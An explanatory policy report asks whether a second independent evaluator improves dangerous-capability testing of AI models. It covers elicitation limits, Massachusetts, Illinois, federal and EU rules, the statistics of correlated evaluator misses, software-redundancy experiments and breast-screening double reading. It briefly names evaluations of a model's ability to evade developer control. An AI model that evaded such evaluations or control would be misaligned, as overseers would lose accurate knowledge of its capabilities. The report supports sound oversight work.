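# Does requiring two independent evaluators improve assessments of dangerous AI capabilities?

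## What is being tested, and what current rules require

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the model's capacity to act outside its developer's control. The evaluator is the organisation that runs the tests and signs the findings. It is often the developer itself, but it can also be an outside evaluator, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or the American nonprofit METR.

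Policy writers tend to use a broader term, third-party assessment, for any work in which outsiders assess, audit or verify an AI system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company reviewing itself, and that they bring more varied methods and expertise. The case for a second outside evaluator is mostly that it would add still more variety in methods and expertise. The Center also warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

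The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A capability test covers only part of this risk, because it provides evidence about whether the model can do these things but not about whether anyone will try or whether the developer's safeguards would stop them.

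Developers use the test result to decide whether to release a model. Large developers commonly publish a framework that sets capability thresholds in advance. If testing shows that a model has reached a threshold, the company will add stronger safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or withhold it. From 1 January 2028 the Illinois Act will require large developers to publish such a framework and describe in it how they review test results and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but the developer will still make that decision.

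Two kinds of mistake are possible at this point. A miss is a finding that a capability is absent when it is present, and the model may then be released with safeguards too weak for what it can do. A false alarm is a finding that a capability is present when it is absent, which causes delay or restrictions on customers who meant no harm.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a practice server with a known flaw. The evaluator describes the server in one message and asks for the commands to break in. The model's reply contains a small error, so the commands fail and the model scores zero.

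Now the evaluator connects the same model to a command line, so that the model can run commands, read the error messages and correct its mistakes. The evaluator also gives it a file for notes and twenty attempts, and it breaks in on the seventh attempt.

The two tests use the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries. Choosing one is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts to get the best performance a model can give. The zero in the first test was an elicitation failure, meaning that the model scored below its ability because the evaluator did not draw that ability out.

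This means that one genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so with this set-up and budget. To show that the model cannot do the task, an evaluator would have to rule out every set-up an attacker might try, including harnesses nobody has written yet. An evaluator typically has a few weeks, while attackers have as long as the model stays available. A score is therefore best read as a lower limit on what the model can do.

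Passed tests can mislead too. The answer may have been in the model's training data, the practice server may have been far easier than a defended one, or the grading software may have accepted a wrong answer. But a sceptic can check the record of a successful run. The record of a failed run is sometimes useful, for instance when it shows that a tool crashed or that the model refused the request. More often it shows only that the model failed, and the reader cannot tell whether a better set-up would have helped.

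The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must cover, among other things, under-elicitation, which means that testing failed to bring out everything the model can do. A second evaluator could also address this problem by testing the model with different prompts and a different harness to see whether the lower limit on its capabilities rises.

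### Four arrangements that people call "two evaluators"

The phrase "two evaluators examined the model" can describe four different arrangements. Only one of them has both evaluators judge the same evidence, like two doctors reading the same X-ray.

The developer tests its own model, and one outside evaluator also tests it. The developer knows the model best and has the earliest access and the largest computing budget, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a low score. The outside evaluator does not have that reason, but it usually has less time and less access to the model. These differences should lead the two to make different mistakes, unless the outside evaluator uses the developer's prompts or test questions, since it may then repeat their flaws.

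Two outside evaluators can also test the same capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit flaws in a company's network, so that either can catch what the other missed. The benefit depends on how much their tests differ. If both use the same tasks in the same harness, the second run will reveal errors in execution, such as an unnoticed tool crash, but will repeat any faults in the tasks.

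Another arrangement is division of labour, in which one outside evaluator tests for cyberattack capabilities and the other tests for biological ones. Only one outsider examines each capability, even though the report names two. This can be a sensible way to get expertise, since few organisations are good at both subjects. But it adds no protection against a miss within either subject, because the cyber specialist never runs the biology tests and so can't notice if the biologist's test harness is poor.

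Finally, one outsider may review another's report. The reviewer can notice that a conclusion goes further than the evidence, that ten attempts were too few, or that an obvious test is missing. But finding an ability that the first evaluator failed to draw out requires running the model again.

A rule that required two evaluators without further detail would let the developer choose among these arrangements. The developer would have good reason to split the subjects between the evaluators, to avoid paying for the same work twice.

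### Massachusetts

The most demanding American proposal on outside testing is the Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026), which Senator Rush offered on 23 July 2026. It would require a large developer to engage "at least 1 third party" to evaluate its models for each category of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to do so within 30 days of publishing each of its own risk reports, and at least every 120 days in any case.

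Under the amendment, the evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering the model's capabilities, how someone might misuse them and the developer's safeguards. It would also judge how far the models can automate AI research. It would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and it would publish its own report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer. The evaluator must be financially independent of the developer, though the developer may pay it at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

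Of the four arrangements, the text results in the developer plus one outsider, with some report review. The evaluator must also examine the developer's latest risk report and state whether it disagrees with any of the claims, so it will have read the developer's conclusion before signing its own.

The amendment lets a developer divide the work among "multiple third parties focused on different categories of catastrophic risk", provided that together they perform all the duties and each states the scope of what it did. A developer that hired two firms on these terms would still get only one outside finding per category. The text neither prohibits nor requires hiring two firms for the same category or changing firms every 120 days. Changing firms would provide a second opinion of sorts, but four months later and possibly on a newer model.

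The amendment also provides for a yearly outside audit of whether the developer has complied with the law's other requirements. The auditor checks documents and internal controls and does not repeat the evaluator's tests. The amendment does not bar one firm from doing both jobs, but the firm would have to disclose its other engagements with the developer.

None of this is law yet. The Senate passed the AI provisions on 24 July as part of a $575.4 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version on 8 July, by 148 votes to 2, with no provisions on frontier AI (the most capable models). The package has been in a conference committee since 30 July, where three members of each chamber try to agree on one text. According to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the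 first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026), the senators are Finegold (who sponsored the AI provisions), Rodrigues and Durant, and the representatives are Michlewitz, Fiola and Soter.

The session ends on 5 January 2027, and bills that have not reached the governor by then expire. On 17 November, *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reported that Michael Moran, the House majority leader, did not expect the Legislature to finish all 13 bills then outstanding. The package was still stuck on 3 December. Mendelsohn reports that Michlewitz conceded that some of the 12 bills in conference might not be finished, while Rodrigues was optimistic. The evaluation rule will survive only if the committee finishes this bill, the House accepts a section that its own version lacks, and Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI safeguards out of her original proposal, agrees.

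AI companies disagree about the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic has called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI opposes it, arguing that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks at issue, and that states should adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google sides with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Moberg (2026) reported in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* that Senator Finegold thinks AI regulation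 should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards.

OpenAI's worry about delay is hard to reconcile fully with the amendment, which does not make a release wait for the evaluator's report. The timing of evaluations depends on the calendar and the developer's risk reports. Ryan adds that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Reviews could still slow a company down by taking up staff time or making it reluctant to launch during an evaluation, and a second evaluator would add to any such burden. But the Massachusetts debate is about requiring one thorough outside evaluation every four months, and the public arguments have not yet addressed using two evaluators.

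### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law on 7 July 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 1 January 2028 at the earliest, each must retain "a third party" once a year to audit its compliance with the Act's framework and transparency requirements. California and New York, the only other states with frontier AI laws, have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

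The single auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. If a developer ran the tests it had promised to run, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if those tests had missed a dangerous capability. The Act also requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The report published with each new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. Neither requirement sets a minimum number of evaluators, so a developer could lawfully report that none were involved.

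Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in July 2026 that comes closer to requiring two outside reviewers, though each would do a different job. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, from any developer that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the bill, explains that the auditor certifies that the company follows its published framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework, if followed, is adequate.

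A very large developer would therefore deal with two outside bodies, but the bill does not require them to test the same capability and compare results. It calls for one verification organisation, which must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. That organisation may subcontract parts of the work to specialists, which would again divide the subjects among evaluators, but it remains responsible for all of the work.

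The bill addresses the danger of a miss differently, by penalising the evaluator. The Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for revoking a verification organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to carry out. This gives a lone evaluator a reason to look hard, but does not provide a second test harness or ideas the evaluator would not have had.

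Its findings could carry more force than those in Massachusetts. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a verification organisation that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. Because one organisation's judgement could lead to a suspension, a false alarm would also matter more than it does under the state texts.

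LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If passed in its present form, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing and verification for catastrophic risk, a ban that appears to cover the Massachusetts evaluation rule. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

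### The European Union, and a rule that does require two

The EU's Code of Practice ties testing to release more directly than the state texts do. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, signatories proceed with development and deployment only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and before release they send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that covers, among other things, any external evaluations.

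According to the overview, signatories must give "sufficient numbers of independent external evaluators" free access to the most advanced versions of the model after release, including variants with minimal safety constraints, unless an equally safe model is available to them. The overview does not specify how many evaluators are sufficient or mention any duty to have two of them test the same capability. Several might still do so by chance, since the access is meant for more than one.

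EU law does require two independent evaluators for some financial products. Structured finance products are bundles of loans that a bank cuts into slices and sells to investors, who rely on credit ratings to judge how likely each slice is to default. Many highly rated slices failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and the EU later amended its regulation on credit rating agencies. Since 2013, an issuer that wants a rating for such a product has had to appoint at least two agencies to rate it independently of each other. The two may not belong to the same group, and the regulation restricts shareholdings and shared directors between them.

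The credit rating rule is more exact than any of the AI texts. It specifies the number of agencies, requires both to assess the same question and defines their independence from each other, whereas the Massachusetts amendment defines independence only from the developer. Even so, the same issuer picks and pays both agencies, and each works largely from information the issuer supplies. The rule is evidence that legislators can write such a duty and that a market can operate under it, but it does not show whether the second rating made the first more accurate.

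## How much a second evaluator can add when errors are shared

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that both miss it could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### The chance that both miss

If one evaluator misses a share p₁ of real capabilities, the other misses a share p₂, and their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is p₁ × p₂. If each misses 30%, the share that both miss is 9%.

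If their misses are related, the true figure will differ from this product, and statisticians call the difference the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each evaluator's misses gives the correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the evaluators always miss the same capabilities. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging the definition gives:

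P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two evaluators each miss 30% of capabilities and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both miss 9% at ρ = 0, 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1, where the second evaluator adds nothing. When both have the same miss rate p, adding the second lowers the miss rate by (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p), so a correlation of 0.5 removes half the benefit of a second evaluator with uncorrelated errors. AI evaluators could easily have correlated errors, for example because they use the same public test tasks or have the same limited access to the model.

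Correlation matters even more when each evaluator rarely misses a capability. If two evaluators each miss 1% of capabilities and their errors are unrelated, both would miss 1 in 10,000. A correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises that to about 21 in 10,000.

### Turning two findings into one decision

Using two evaluators also requires a rule for when they disagree. Under an "either suffices" rule, a finding from one evaluator is enough to treat the capability as present, while a "both must agree" rule requires findings from both. The table assumes that each evaluator misses 30% of real capabilities and raises a false alarm on 10% of models that lack the capability, and that ρ is the same for both kinds of error.

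| Rule | Misses, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Either suffices | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree | 51% | 1% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

A second evaluator makes misses more common if both must agree that a dangerous capability is present, because either one can then block a correct finding. A law that required two evaluators without specifying how to combine their findings could therefore make a miss more likely than with one evaluator.

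Sending disagreements to a third evaluator gives error rates between those of the two rules. If the third has the same error rates as the others and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the final decision will miss 21.6% of capabilities and raise false alarms on 2.8% of harmless models. The third evaluator sees only the disagreements, so it cannot catch the 9% of capabilities that both of the others missed.

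The "either suffices" rule suits tests where a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but it produces more false alarms, which burden the developer and its customers. If one model in ten has the capability, adding a second evaluator with unrelated errors prevents about 2 misses per 100 models and causes about 8 more false alarms. Leaving aside the fee, the second evaluator is therefore worth having if a miss does at least four times as much harm as a false alarm. Correlated errors don't change that threshold, because they reduce the prevented misses and the extra false alarms by the same proportion. However, the fee stays the same while the benefit shrinks.

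Missing a capability that could help someone kill dozens of people probably meets that criterion, even though most misses would never lead to an attack. False alarms are also easier to catch from the test records than misses are. Requiring both evaluators to agree makes more sense for a drastic step such as suspending a model that many people already use. Breast screening programmes face the same choice between rules and have data on the harms of each.

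### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced shared errors long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The usual reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter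 the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two cases, eight programs failed.

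Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The correlation between their failures was only about 0.22, but when errors are rare, even a modest correlation can greatly increase the number of shared failures. The same Irvine program also failed in all 323 cases where another Virginia program failed.

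About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of these faults. A shared teacher is not a good explanation, since in their preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities.

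The experiment used students and one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms were inaccurate. People also sometimes read too much into the finding. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three programs voting together were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. That improvement was much smaller than independence would have implied, and some single programs still beat some groups of three.

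### Why evaluators who never speak still miss the same things

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves that two teams that never communicate will still make correlated mistakes whenever some inputs are harder than others. The paper is about programs, but the argument applies directly to evaluators.

A capability's difficulty is the share of all possible evaluators that would miss it. If half of dangerous capabilities are easy to find, with a difficulty of 6%, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 54%, a randomly chosen evaluator would miss 30% overall. Two randomly chosen evaluators kept completely apart would both miss an easy capability with probability 0.06² and a hard one with probability 0.54². On average, both would miss 14.8% of capabilities, well above the 9% expected if their misses were statistically independent.

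This happens because a miss by one evaluator is evidence about the capability. If one evaluator has missed it, there is a 90% chance that it is one of the hard ones, so the chance that the other evaluator misses it too rises from 30% to 49%. In general:

P(both miss) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every capability is equally hard to find. Eckhardt and Lee showed that independently chosen software versions fail independently only in this situation. It is very unlikely to hold for AI capabilities, since some show up in the first prompt while others need a purpose-built harness. Keeping evaluators apart can stop them from copying each other, but it doesn't reduce the shared error that comes from some capabilities being harder to find.

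The extreme case is a capability that every evaluator misses, perhaps because it appears only with a tool that nobody has built yet. Suppose 10% of capabilities are hidden from everyone, and each evaluator independently misses 22% of the rest. One evaluator then misses 10% + 90% × 22%, or about 30%. Two evaluators together miss 10% + 90% × 22% × 22%, or about 14%. Adding more evaluators of the same kind brings the share missed closer to 10% but never below it.

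| Similar evaluators | All miss: unrelated errors | All miss: half easy, half hard | All miss: 10% hidden from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 29.8% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.9% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 10.05% |

The last two columns look almost the same with two evaluators, where the correlations are about 0.27 and 0.26, but very different with five. A regulator therefore could not learn from ρ between two evaluators whether a third or fourth would help. Eckhardt and Lee raised a related doubt about earlier models of shared failure, questioning whether a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of a joint error varies from one input to another.

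In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI and got results close to such a floor. They gave the original specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models, which wrote 48 programs that passed the entry test. In a million test cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The main fault was that many programs drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

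When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But nearly all the groups that did fail still had about 419 failures each, because the faulty programs outvoted any correct one. A specialist in geometry could have prevented these shared failures, but writing the programs in a different language or with a different company's system did not reliably prevent them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, across 67 frontier models, shared failures similarly limit the gain from combining answers.

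### Choosing a second evaluator with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone works in roughly the same way and so finds the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They asked what happens if a manager makes the teams use different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between the two patterns:

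P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which here means that each evaluator tends to catch what the other misses. In the earlier example, evaluator A misses 6% of one half of capabilities and 54% of the other half. Suppose evaluator B uses a different method and has the reverse pattern. Each still misses 30% overall, but the chance that both miss a given capability is 0.06 × 0.54, or 3.2%, in either half, compared with 9% if their errors were unrelated.

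In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, but they thought a weaker claim was reasonable. If two methods are equally good on average but differ at all in how difficult particular cases are for them, using each once should leave fewer joint failures than using either method twice, even when the correlation is positive.

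*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) describes the closest experiment to using two evaluators. Participants looked for hidden faults in a finished product, much as evaluators look for hidden capabilities in a finished model. The researchers planted eight faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. They trained some computer science students to read the code and others to test how the program behaved, and analysed results from 27 code readers and 36 testers.

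A code reader missed 42.6% of the faults on average and a tester 48.3%. From the miss rate for each fault, the researchers calculated what different pairs would miss:

| Pair | Faults that both would miss | If misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One code reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Pairs of one code reader and one tester did best, even though testers did worse than code readers on their own. The correlation in the joint-miss formula was about 0.26 for two code readers, 0.29 for two testers and −0.07 for a mixed pair. Code readers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of code readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of code readers and 28% of testers missed another.

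The mixed pair did better on both programs, but its advantage was smaller on the program where faults that were harder for one method to find also tended slightly to be harder for the other. On that program, the mixed pair would miss 19.9% of the faults, compared with 23.5% for two code readers.

These numbers probably overstate how much a second evaluator adds. There were only 16 faults, and the researchers chose ones that either method could in principle find, which excluded faults that neither could find. AI models may have capabilities that no current method would reveal.

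The kind of difference between evaluators also matters. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems, then combined groups of the programs by voting. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all three programs came from the same model, this fell to 27%. Changing only the style of the prompt made almost no difference.

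The failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is discouraging because evaluators most need a second opinion on hard cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found substantial overlap in errors among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two evaluators that use language models to write tasks or grade answers could therefore share errors even if the models come from different companies.

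### A bigger budget or a second evaluator

The money for a second evaluator could instead pay the existing one to test for longer. Which is better depends on why the existing evaluator misses dangerous capabilities.

An evaluator can miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, an evaluator that makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no success. With 40 attempts, the chance falls to 13%. A second evaluator that made 20 attempts in an identical harness would lower the chance by the same amount, but it would also have to pay to set up its own tests, so doubling the existing evaluator's attempts is a better way to reduce this kind of miss.

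Other misses come from the method. If the harness lacks a tool the model needs, the model will fail on every attempt.

Most evaluators presumably miss some capabilities because their method could never find them and others through bad luck. Suppose an evaluator misses 30% of capabilities, half for each reason. If setting up the tests used half of the original budget, doubling the budget pays for three times as many attempts. The miss rate then falls to about 15.5%, and more testing with the same method can't bring it below 15%.

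Spending the same money on an equally good second evaluator gives a joint miss rate of 9% + 21% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two evaluators' errors. This rate is 9% if the errors are unrelated, and it stays below the 15.5% achieved by giving one evaluator a bigger budget if ρ is below about 0.31. But if the second evaluator has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the two together will still miss about 18%, so the bigger budget is the better choice.

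The second evaluator does not have to be as good as the first. If their errors are unrelated, a second evaluator that misses half of all capabilities would leave a joint miss rate of 15%, slightly better than the rate with the doubled budget, while one that misses 60% would leave 18%, which is worse. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that a very different method can be a poor choice if it is also much less reliable.

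The choice is harder when the budget is fixed and hiring a second evaluator means giving the first one less. Littlewood and colleagues proved in their paper on fault detection that if two methods are equally effective for the same effort, the best plan is to split the effort between them as evenly as possible. The proof depends on the methods being equally effective, which may not hold when set-up costs are high. If the budget barely covers one good harness and a few weeks of testing, and it is split, both evaluators may miss the capability because neither had time to look properly.

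An evaluator can get some idea of whether it needs more attempts or a different method by counting how many different tasks the model has solved as the attempts add up. If the count is still rising when the money runs out, the model would probably solve more tasks with more attempts. If the count levelled off long before then, the rest of the money would be better spent on a second evaluator who uses a different method.

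## What a second reader finds in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-measured case of two examiners judging the same thing. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the programme records both opinions. Researchers can identify much of what both readers missed from cancers diagnosed later. The programmes also screen many women, which matters because fewer than one in a hundred has a cancer found at any one screen, and the second reader changes the outcome for only a few of those.

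The first radiologist reads the mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second radiologist reads the same mammogram, in some programmes without knowing the first decision. If they disagree, the programme's combination rule may be to recall every woman whom either reader flagged, ask a third reader to decide, or have two radiologists settle the case together. Recalled women have further imaging and sometimes a biopsy to find out whether the recall was a false alarm. If a woman who wasn't recalled is diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening appointment, it counts as an interval cancer.

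Interval cancers, which are found between screens, are an imperfect count of misses. Some grew after the mammogram, and some cancers that were already present go unnoticed until the next screen. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed 115,973 women screened by five UK services in 2015 and 2016. The services found 876 cancers at that screen, another 336 were found before the next screen, and 789 were found at the next screen. Nobody knows exactly how many of those 789 a better reader could have caught at the first screen.

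### The Dutch series

The cleanest figures on what a second reader adds come from *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018). The study covered 99,013 consecutive screens in the south of the Netherlands between July 2013 and January 2015. Thirteen radiologists read the screens, and each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. The second reader did not know the first reader's decision, and the programme recalled any woman whom either reader flagged.

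The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers flagged another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6% of women screened, and the detection rate rose from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000.

That is about 7.5 extra recalls for each extra cancer, and 6.5 of those recalls were false alarms. The first readers needed only 4.8 recalls per cancer. A second reader's additional findings are therefore less reliable than the first reader's, as one would expect, since the first reader has already found the obvious cancers. Most of the additional recalls were fairly mild for the women, 69% of whom had only further imaging, without a biopsy.

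The second reading was also cheap. Coolen and colleagues estimated that a Dutch screen cost €66 in 2014, with less than 10% going to the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second reading cost at most €3.30 per woman, or roughly €4,000 per extra cancer, excluding the cost of following up the recalls.

The Dutch data also allow a rough estimate of how much the two readers' misses overlapped. Another 162 women had interval cancers, and six had cancers that both radiologists missed but a check on the radiographers' own suspicions caught, bringing the total to 866 known cancers. The first readers missed 250 of them (29%), and both readers missed 168 (19%). If second readers were as good as first readers on average, the correlation between their misses was about 0.54, close to the 0.5 used in the earlier worked example.

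But this probably overstates the overlap, because no reader could have seen a tumour that had not yet grown. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If a quarter of the Dutch interval cancers count as misses, the first readers missed about 17% of visible cancers, both readers missed about 6%, and the correlation falls to about 0.23. Depending on which of the two counts is used, the second reader caught between a third and two thirds of the cancers the first had missed.

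A second reader added less in another programme, which settled disagreements by consensus and arbitration. Detection there was 4.2–4.8 per 1,000 with one reader and 4.6–5.2 with two, according to work by Posso and colleagues that Coolen and colleagues cite. Posso and colleagues found no significant increase and concluded that the second reader was not worth the cost. Coolen and colleagues attribute the different result largely to the design of the programme and to their own larger sample.

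### Arbitration in England

In England's programme, a disagreement between readers does not automatically lead to a recall. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 centres. *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* (Yee) reports that 11 of the centres sent disagreements to a third reader and 22 used a consensus process. Only 12 hid the first reader's decision from the second.

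The first readers alone would have recalled 38,295 women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised that to 49,857, but arbitration cut it to 32,863. The programme recalled 5,432 fewer women than the first readers alone would have, yet the 7,055 cancers it found included 627 that only the second reader had spotted.

| | First reader alone | Either reader suffices | Disagreements arbitrated |
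|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: women recalled | 3.0% | 3.6% | not used |
| Netherlands: cancers found per 1,000 | 6.2 | 7.0 | not used |
| England: women recalled | 4.76% | 6.19% | 4.08% |
| England: cancers found per 1,000 | 8.0 | unknown | 8.8 |

Arbitration can bring the recall rate below the first reader's own because arbitrators also review the women whom only the first reader flagged, and clear many of them. Most disagreements turn out to be false alarms. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 5,635 disagreements sent to arbitration over two screening rounds in one English service. The arbitrators sent 1,519 of these women for assessment, and 128 had cancer, or about one in 44 of all the disagreements.

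The table says "unknown" because women whom the arbitrators cleared had no further tests, so a cancer that one reader had correctly flagged could have gone undiagnosed. The first reader's figure of 8.0 leaves out any such cancers, so it may be too low, which would make the gain from double reading look larger than it was. The English study used a year of screening results and did not report interval cancers, which would have revealed some of these mistakes.

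The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies with 235,708 mammograms. There were 220 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms with one reader and 172 with two readers and consensus or arbitration. Across seven studies, cancer detection rose from 460 to 497 per 100,000 with a second reader. The accuracy studies behind the guideline date from before digital mammography, and none of the evidence showed whether fewer women died. When the guideline group voted on the size of the benefit, ten members chose "small", nine chose "moderate", and one abstained. The group also noted that a second reader helps more when the readers are not very experienced.

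### Whether the extra cancers matter

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary surgery and worry. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosed cancer is real, and a biopsy correctly confirms it.

The objection to double reading is that second readers may find a disproportionate share of overdiagnosed cancers, meaning those that would never have caused harm. In England, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The additional invasive cancers were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and fewer had reached the lymph nodes. The invasive cancers that Dutch second readers found also tended to be less aggressive, with 59% of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that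 first readers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warned that some of the extra cancers "may be overdiagnosed".

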